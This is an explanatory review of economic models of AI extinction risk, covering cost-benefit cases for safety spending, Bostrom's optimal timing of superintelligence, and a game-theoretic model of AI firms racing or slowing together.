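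The margin is thin because most of these inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million, and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. But on the cautious inputs, the package stops being worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 points, and nobody can estimate the reduction precisely enough to distinguish 0.06 from 0.1.

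The case for the AI spending rests on a much weaker assumption. On the same cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who doubts the package as a whole could easily accept that the AI spending would reduce the risk by that much.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much it would be best to spend.

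In the model, one person stands for the whole of society. This person has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it comes later. In the main case, V includes nothing for future generations.

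At the best level of spending, the person gains nothing by moving one more dollar from consumption to safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

x/c = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

The ratio of safety spending to consumption therefore equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones uses $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones regards these inputs as low and concludes that spending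 at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be optimal.

In its baseline, the full version assumes that the risk is 1 percent over ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. Jones varies these assumptions one at a time and also runs 10 million simulations that draw most of them at random, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent.

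| Case | Best spending, percent of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| Baseline, plus weight on as many future people as are alive now | 29.5 |
| Average of the simulations | 8.1 |

The 8.3 percent and 8.1 percent figures are similar by coincidence, since one comes from a single lower-risk case and the other averages very different cases. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or very hard to reduce, for example if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Under this model, spending nothing is therefore best for anyone who accepts the sceptical forecasters' estimate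 of 0.12 percent by 2100.

### A check on the percentages

These shares of GDP look too high for the value of life they are based on. In slides from August 2025, Jones explains that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is worth only $25,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

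The mismatch comes from treating ten years as one period. The equations use all ten years of spending to work out how far the risk falls, but they measure the value of life in single years of consumption, so ten years of sacrifice count the same as one. If both calculations used ten years, each of the table's ten-year results would apply to a risk ten times higher. The best level of spending would be 15.8 percent of GDP if the risk over the decade is 10 percent, 8.3 percent if it is 5 percent, and zero at the baseline risk of 1 percent. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, and the best level would reach 1 percent of GDP at a risk of about 2.6 percent. Many more of the simulations would also give zero as the best level.

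The short calculation needs the same correction. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life valued at $10 million, it justifies spending $1,000 per person once, not every year. For the United States, that is about $330 billion over the decade, close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

The corrected baseline gives zero while the package passes because the two make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. At the baseline rate in Jones's model, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much, though their package also covers pandemics and war. People alive today therefore have reason enough to pay only if the risk is several percent within a decade or if there are enough cheap measures that work well. It is easier to believe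 that such measures exist for the first few billion dollars of spending than for the first few trillion.

### What the world spends now

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Two pages of an online wiki give higher, conflicting totals. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the total at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, and *Safety Research & Resources* puts it at $250 million to $400 million, including about $160 million from governments. The second page lists companies' spending on their own safety teams as undisclosed.

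That missing item could be the largest. Anthropic reported that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. If OpenAI put the same share of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute this year into safety, it would spend about $3 billion.

Even several billion dollars is far below what Jones recommends. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount for the United States is at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. According to the slides, $100 billion is straightforward to justify. By comparison, analysts expect the largest US cloud companies to invest about $800 billion this year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). US government AI contracts and grants of every kind totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

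Current spending no longer looks so small next to Shulman and Thornley's allowance of $10 billion over a decade, or $1 billion a year. But that allowance was a rough guess at the cost of some useful projects, and much more spending would pass their test if good projects remain. An extra $10 billion would still have to lower the risk by only 1 in 65,000 to pass.

### The price of a life when everyone is at risk

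Both calculations take a price that economists estimated for small, separate risks and apply it to a disaster that could kill everyone. That price cannot hold for large risks, since hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Shulman and Thornley stay fairly close to the risks usually studied. Their package lowers each American's risk by 5.5 in 10,000, and studies often use reductions of 1 in 10,000. Jones's baseline assumes a reduction about six times as large as the package's.

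Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that people will pay on this scale. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. The economist Judith Chevalier doubts the comparison in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She points out that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, no country can limit protection from extinction to its own people.

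Chevalier suggests asteroids as a better comparison. Over ten years, by a generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to find asteroids and learn to deflect them. Chevalier guesses that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population in a ten-year period by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method gives for a life ten years from now. Yet only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 poll thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The low spending is therefore weak evidence that people place little value on survival, and better evidence that governments spend too little on rare disasters even when voters approve. Voters will find spending on AI harder to judge because there is no agreement on the risk.

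It is also unclear whether extinction is only as bad as all the individual deaths added together, a question Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. If it is worse, the usual price put on it is too low. But a calculation based on present self-interest leaves out much of what could make it worse, such as the loss of everyone who would have been born later.

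Lashkari also doubts that safety spending and AI development are separate choices. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect development, so they would delay its benefits as well as cost money. Jones takes those benefits as given here and deals with them in an earlier paper on how much risk people should accept for faster growth. Lashkari adds that people may dislike not knowing the odds. A planner who prepares for the worst plausible estimate would spend more than one who uses the average.

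### Worth paying together, not alone

Jones's single person both pays for safety and receives all the benefit. No real person or government is in that position, and Chevalier notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending.

Individuals acting alone have the least self-interested reason to pay. Split evenly, Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $1,200 and give each about $1,960 worth of safety, so a selfish voter should support a tax that pays for it. But the same selfish voter should not donate the $1,200, because a single donation lowers the donor's own risk by an amount worth far less than a cent, and the rest of the benefit goes to other people. Shulman and Thornley accept that working for a safer world is in few people's interest, even though many would benefit from one.

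Countries face a milder form of the problem. In the online discussion of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord points out that Britain has a fifth of the US population and puts a much lower value on a statistical life, so the benefit-cost ratio would be about 25 times worse there. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone. The table adds the European Union, with 450 million people and half the American value of a statistical life, as Chevalier suggests for Europe.

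| | Benefit | Share of the benefit | Payment in proportion to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $646 billion | 58 percent | $581 billion |
| European Union | $440 billion | 40 percent | $396 billion |
| Britain | $26 billion | 2 percent | $23 billion |
| Together | $1,112 billion | 100 percent | $1,000 billion |

The United States, the EU and Britain would each decline to fund the programme alone, but all three gain if they share the cost. If Britain drops out, the programme is still worthwhile for the other two, so Britain can save $23 billion by staying out. If the United States or the EU drops out, the programme fails. The smaller a country's share of the benefit, the higher a project's return has to be before the country will fund it alone. A government that receives 2 percent of the benefit needs a project that returns $50 for every dollar spent.

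The benefits to people alive today can justify the total cost of a project without giving any one government a reason to pay it. Selfish countries in which nobody cares about future generations can therefore leave worthwhile projects unfunded.

### Whether to argue from present interests only

Ord agrees that cost-benefit analysis is useful but thinks advocates should go beyond it. Few voters or politicians find it moving, and some dislike it. Concern for future generations can be popular, which lets a government achieve more than it could with a cost-benefit test alone. Ord also argues that such concern need not lead to extreme sacrifices. Someone can believe that all people matter equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the living.

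Ord also objects that cost-benefit analysis should judge each part of a package separately. If the whole only just passes, some parts probably fail, so a government would fund less than $400 billion. Officials also distrust large spending decisions that depend on guesses about effectiveness.

Thornley answers that the cautious inputs understate how good the package is and that each part might pass with more realistic ones. An honest guess about the risk is also as likely to be too low as too high. This second point helps only if the guess is unbiased, and people who propose a programme have reasons to be optimistic about it.

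Thornley and Ord turn out to be close on their main disagreement. Thornley says that cost-benefit analysis should decide which policies advocates ask for, and that advocates may defend those policies with any honest argument, including one about future generations. He still wants advocates to commit to asking only for policies that pass a cost-benefit test, because people may otherwise fear that a movement devoted to the distant future will go too far at their expense. A government also needs to know how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars, and it can't work that out from a general concern for posterity. Ord replies that a small policy which fails the test is hardly undemocratic, and Thornley agrees. They still disagree about how much to expect from sharing costs between countries, since Ord thinks international agreements are too hard to achieve for the argument to depend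 on them.

### Refuges and other goods for later generations

Shulman and Thornley call measures that would help later generations a great deal, but people alive today hardly at all, pure longtermist goods. Their main example is a refuge, a large shelter in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. It would save almost none of the people alive today, but it could save everyone who comes after them. A refuge is close to what Rangel calls a forward good, and a selfish generation would not build it.

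Shulman and Thornley would justify spending on refuges by what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. They think $1.65 billion a year is enough for extensive refuges, and the government could spend that much if Americans would give an average of $5 a year each. They see signs that people could come to care more. In one survey, 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Because this money would come from altruism, it is a separate addition to the case from present self-interest.

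Shulman and Thornley expect a policy that serves only people alive today to reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to future generations, except that it would not fund refuges. The best measures are already worth their cost to people alive today, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of getting loose and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance lowers the total by half a percentage point. Once a government has halved one, halving the other lowers the total by only a quarter of a point.

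This argument is weaker for AI if the most effective measure also places a large burden on people alive today. Shulman and Thornley list slowing down dangerous technologies among the policies that could burden the living too heavily. Funding for safety research easily passes their test, but a long delay in AI development may not, because it also postpones cures.

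## The view that present self-interest favours speed

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could cure most of what kills people, those alive today could still miss the benefit, either because AI kills them or because they die of something else while waiting for it to become safer. Someone who cares only about their own life has to weigh these two risks, and with a few decades left, they might accept a sizeable risk of catastrophe to get the technology in time.

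The value of surviving the dangerous period is a reason to spend on safety. It is also a reason not to wait, because the more AI would improve life, the more a person loses by dying before it arrives. The commercial reward for being first gives companies another reason to hurry, but this argument applies to anyone who expects to die.

### Growth against a risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks whether the benefits of AI are worth the danger. In the paper's simple version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

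v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, people should stop when v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Raising v from 6 to 10 then takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, or 40 years of growth at 10 percent. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is about one in three.

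Economists often assume that people value extra riches less than log utility implies. The coefficient of risk aversion measures this effect and is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, people should stop using AI after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1 percent, the ratio of growth to yearly risk, g/δ, is only 5, and Americans should not start at all, even under log utility. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up".

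Poorer people have more to gain. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average should accept a total risk of about 10 percent.

### One case in numbers

In the second version, people either adopt AI now or never do. If they adopt it, everyone dies at once with probability δ. Otherwise, consumption grows by 10 percent a year forever, compared with 2 percent without AI.

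With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life gives 7 − 1/c units of satisfaction, where c is consumption relative to the American average today. An average American gets 6 units now and could never get more than 7, even with unlimited wealth. Jones marks down future years by 1 percent a year for impatience, after allowing for births, and by another 1 percent for ordinary deaths. All future years together are then worth:

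- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7
- With AI that also halves the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, where δ is the risk. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 4.9 percent, or 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in other cases.

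| Risk aversion | Growth of 10 percent | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35 percent | 93.4 percent | 57.2 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

When risk aversion is 2 or higher, even unlimited wealth barely raises the extinction risk people would accept, because those who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more. But medicine can add years of life, which extinction takes away, so a large enough medical gain can offset a large risk. The selfish case for speed therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, at least in rich countries.

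Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden added it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), an extension of Jones's paper. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was best in some cases where the original results had included no pause.

### When existing people would want superintelligence

A standard argument for caution rests on Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves those lives out and asks when people alive today should want AI far more capable than any human (superintelligence) to arrive. He compares them to a patient considering heart surgery, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

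The paper assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 percent.

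Bostrom then assumes that people can wait while safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table uses results from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, for example from 20 percent to 18 percent. Each row adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
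|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3 percent a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also matter less in a long life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

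Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At 3 percent a year, they are worth only about 33 years today, so people have less reason to hurry. But discounting shortens the wait if life after launch is much better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

The speed of safety research matters as much as the initial risk. With a risk of 50 percent today and every year counted equally, people should launch at once if safety work lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, because waiting gains them so little. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, they should wait 9.4 years. If it falls by 50 percent a year, they should wait only 3.9 years, because the work is soon done.

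Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the system existed today, the best pause before launch would be about four months at an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent. In a similar scenario where the system is five years away, people facing a risk of 20 or 50 percent would skip those five years if they could, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Using safety tests to decide when to launch is better than fixing a date, since people can launch early if a system keeps passing and hold back if it fails.

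Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy. A badly designed pause could push development towards less careful countries, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends.

### What a year's delay costs

A simpler calculation shows when one person should accept a year's delay. Suppose AI would kill everyone with probability p if launched now and p′ if launched in a year. The person has a chance m of dying of something else in the meantime, and can expect L years of life after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile if

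1 + (1 − m)(1 − p′) × L ≥ (1 − p) × L

The 1 on the left is the year the person lives through while waiting. If p is 20 percent and L is 1,400 years, launching now gives an expected 1,120 years of life. The table shows how much a year of safety work must lower the risk to make the wait worthwhile.

| Person | Chance of dying of other causes in the year | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07 percent | None |
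| Average of everyone alive today | 0.8 percent | 0.6 percentage points |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5 percent | 2.0 points |
| Someone very old or seriously ill | 10 percent | 8.8 points |

The second and third rows should describe the same person. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by dividing 1 by 40, because a constant yearly risk of death of 2.5 percent produces a life expectancy of 40 years. But people face a low risk for decades and a much higher one in old age. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.8 percent. A short delay therefore exposes the average person to only about a third of the risk of death that the model assumes.

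If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the real death rate lengthens Bostrom's best wait before launch from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would grow older and die faster during the wait, but the best wait is still years rather than months. At an initial risk of 5 percent, launching at once remains best.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years. If it would give them only 60, the average person alive today would accept a year's delay even if the risk did not fall, because they would most likely survive the year and could still expect the full 60 afterwards.

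People of different ages therefore have opposed interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses almost nothing by waiting, but for someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year, waiting is worthwhile only if safety improves very quickly. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as some approaches to public policy do, would make the best launch date earlier.

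The best date would be later if years of life beyond about 70 added little value. Bostrom rejects that premise, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### How the risk of extinction makes people impatient

A person who may not live to enjoy something has a reason to value it less. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates two such risks: ordinary individual death and human extinction. A selfish person treats them the same and discounts the future by roughly m + M, where m is the yearly chance of an ordinary death and M is the yearly chance of extinction. A family that cares about its descendants can offset ordinary deaths with births, but it can't offset extinction, so if it stays the same size, it discounts the future by M alone.

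This leads to a paradox. Suppose a selfish person gets one unit of value a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of dying from ordinary causes. The table shows what the person's future is worth and how much they gain from safety work that permanently lowers the yearly extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points.

| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future | Gain from the safety work |
|---|---|---|
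| 1 percent | 50 | 2.6 |
| 5 percent | 17 | 0.3 |

The same safety work is worth about a ninth as much in the more dangerous world, because the person has less of a future to protect. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why people spend too little on preventing catastrophes. As in Thorstad's argument about lasting danger, the effect is much weaker if the danger ends soon.

Dangers other than AI also affect the best launch date. If a capable system already exists and the initial AI risk is 20 percent, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years. If the world became so dangerous that people's ordinary death rate doubled, the best pause would be under seven months. With an initial AI risk of 50 percent, a medical breakthrough that cut deaths to the level expected after a successful launch would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

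Impatience also makes people less willing to gamble for a long life. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, far more than in most economic models. In Bostrom's choice between launching now and never, with no improvement in the quality of life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent with no discounting to 44 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent, and to 7 percent at 33 percent. Very impatient people therefore have little reason to risk their lives for the distant benefits of AI, even though they also have little selfish reason to support safety work with distant benefits.

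### Criticism and replies

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Many critics in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* object that it leaves out future people. One points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that the paper works out what follows from one moral view, which may be part of a more plausible one, and does not endorse it as the whole truth. This is a good objection to using the paper to set public policy, but a weaker one to using it to describe what selfish people would want, since what they want need not be morally right.

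Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. This does not address the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom leaves for a separate analysis.

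Other critics question the main calculations' assumption that AI either kills everyone or gives everyone a long life. One commenter thinks an AI that obeyed only a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. A selfish person who took this seriously would accept much less risk than the calculations suggest.

Another commenter asks why the paper gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom, who includes such a breakthrough only as a variation, agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but adds that it has been slow so far and that a war or pandemic could wreck civilisation in the meantime. Whether medicine can greatly extend life without superintelligence is probably the most important open question for a selfish person. If ordinary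 research, helped by existing AI systems, can deliver most of the medical gains, there is much less reason to hurry towards a dangerous system.

### If future generations count

People who die during a year's delay lose everything they would have gained from AI. Later generations lose almost nothing from the delay, because their future simply starts a year later, but they would lose everything in an extinction. Giving their interests even a small weight therefore favours waiting.

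In the break-even calculation, the average person in Bostrom's model would accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk by at least 2 percentage points. If the future of later generations counts for as much in total as the future of everyone alive today, a reduction of about 1 point is enough. In Bostrom's older count, later generations have about 90,000 times as many years of life as 8 billion people living 1,400 years each. If all those years count equally, lowering the risk by about 1 in 4.5 million is enough to justify a year's delay.

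People don't have to go nearly that far for the answer to change. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

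Jones finds that if AI makes people richer but does not extend their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future is given more weight. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can instead raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. This second result assumes that people must launch AI now or never. If they can launch it later at a lower risk, later generations still get their longer lives, and concern for them becomes a reason to wait.

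### Wanting both more safety work and an early date

Someone who wants AI soon can still want a lot of safety work. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to a person's life expectancy if 1,400 years are at stake, but less than five months if 40 years are. The more a person would benefit from AI, the more they lose by delay and the more they gain from safety work, provided that the work does not cause a delay.

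Faster safety research can bring the launch forward. With an initial risk of 50 percent and the assumptions in the last row of Bostrom's table, the best wait is 8.4 years if safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, and the risk at launch is about 21 percent. If safety work lowers the risk by 50 percent a year, the best wait is only 3.6 years and the risk at launch is about 4 percent. A selfish person in a hurry therefore has good reason to support more testing and more safety researchers. The same is true of moving compute from customers to safety, which does not slow capability research in Gan's model.

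The conflict arises when safety work requires slower development, as with the cap that Larsen and Dean analyse. With a 20 percent risk, the average person alive today should support a year's delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, while someone very ill should require a reduction of nearly 9 points. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly, which would easily meet the first threshold and might meet the second. A delay of several decades is much harder to justify to anyone who would die before it ended.

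Safety research can also lead a selfish actor to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) argues that actors who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. Suppose a developer would launch a system at a 30 percent risk of catastrophe but not at 40 percent. If a new technique lowered the risk from 40 to 25 percent, the developer would launch, and everyone else would face a 25 percent risk from a system it would otherwise not have launched.

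## The view that rivals can slow down together without altruism

A company that would gain from a slower industry can't slow it alone, and its own best speed depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had room to cooperate because both could lose. Neither had to trust the other or care about its people.

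Fudenberg and Koh model this idea for AI, asking when two firms that care only about profit will keep development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. The answer depends on how large the danger is. When it is moderate, the same two firms could end up either keeping to a safe pace or racing.

Company leaders already talk as if they were in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, describes a panel at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought a pause would be right if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support.

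Companies' calls for restraint are weak evidence of what they will do. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that races does better if its rival slows down, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to call for restraint.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

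A safety threshold is the most capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A firm paces by developing at speed g, so if it starts on the threshold, it stays there. If it races instead, it develops at speed 1 and moves above the threshold at speed 1 − g.

A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Pausing does not end the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety research catches up.

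Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability A′ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βA′)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β because otherwise an endless safe race would be infinitely valuable.

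### Three growth rates

A race is hard to value because the hazard changes as the firms pull away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the changing hazard in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. It is an average of the hazard over the whole race, with more weight on early dates because later profits count for less and the firms may not survive to earn them.

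When the danger takes this form, a firm's expected profits grow at a steady rate under each course of action, and the value of that course is 1/(r − growth rate). The numbers in the table come from the paper's example, where α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard, h, is 0.9.

| What happens, starting from the threshold | Growth rate | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms pace | g(α − β) | 0.5 | 0.400 |
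| Both firms race | α − β − h | 0.1 | 0.345 |
| A leader paces, and a racing rival never catches up | gα − β | 0 | 0.333 |

Each value is a multiple of the firm's current rate of profit. Pacing together is best for both firms, because they grow at half speed without danger. Racing together is second best. The leader that paces alone does worst, because its own progress adds 1 to the growth rate and its rival's progress subtracts 1.

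Comparing these rates gives two cutoffs for h. Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. Pacing alone is better than racing when h is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. The paper's main theorem gives the outcome on each side of these cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
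| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The theorem covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails because either firm can do better by racing forever. Whatever its rival then does, the firm gets at least the value of a joint race, which at that level of danger is more than it would get from pacing.

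The example's numbers look odd because the paper does not say how long a unit of time is, but only their ratios matter. If firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, a unit lasts 30 years, the effective hazard is 3 percent a year, and the cutoffs are about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year.

### Why a leader does not slow down alone

The example's effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs, so both firms would be better off if both paced, but they could still be stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh show why one firm can't end the race by slowing down first.

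The leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. Suppose the leader slows to half speed while the rival keeps racing. The rival closes the gap at a speed of 0.5 and catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader is safe and its profits stay flat. This period is worth 0.150 to the leader.

Whether slowing down was worth it depends on what happens after the rival catches up. Discounting reduces the value of that later period to 55 percent. If both firms then race, the period is worth 0.345 × 0.55, or about 0.189, for a total of 0.340. Racing from the start would have been worth 0.345, so the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and is slightly worse off. If the rival instead starts pacing once it draws level, the later period is worth 0.400 × 0.55, or about 0.220, and the total is 0.370.

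The leader gains about 7 percent by slowing down if its rival will join in, but loses about 1.5 percent if the rival won't. This is why the two equilibria can both exist at the same level of danger, and why a leader needs to know what its rival will do after catching up.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and the leader has to let it, giving up its whole lead. A leader with a long head start may refuse, and if the frontier is already far above the threshold, it may do better to race forever. Even two tied firms eventually reach a point where stopping is no longer worthwhile, because waiting for safety research to catch up would expose them to too much danger for too long. In the example, that point is about 0.65 above the threshold. Two firms racing from the threshold would get there after about 1.3 units of time, and the chance of a disaster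 by then is more than 90 percent. With these numbers, a disaster would probably happen before the firms lost the chance to agree to stop.

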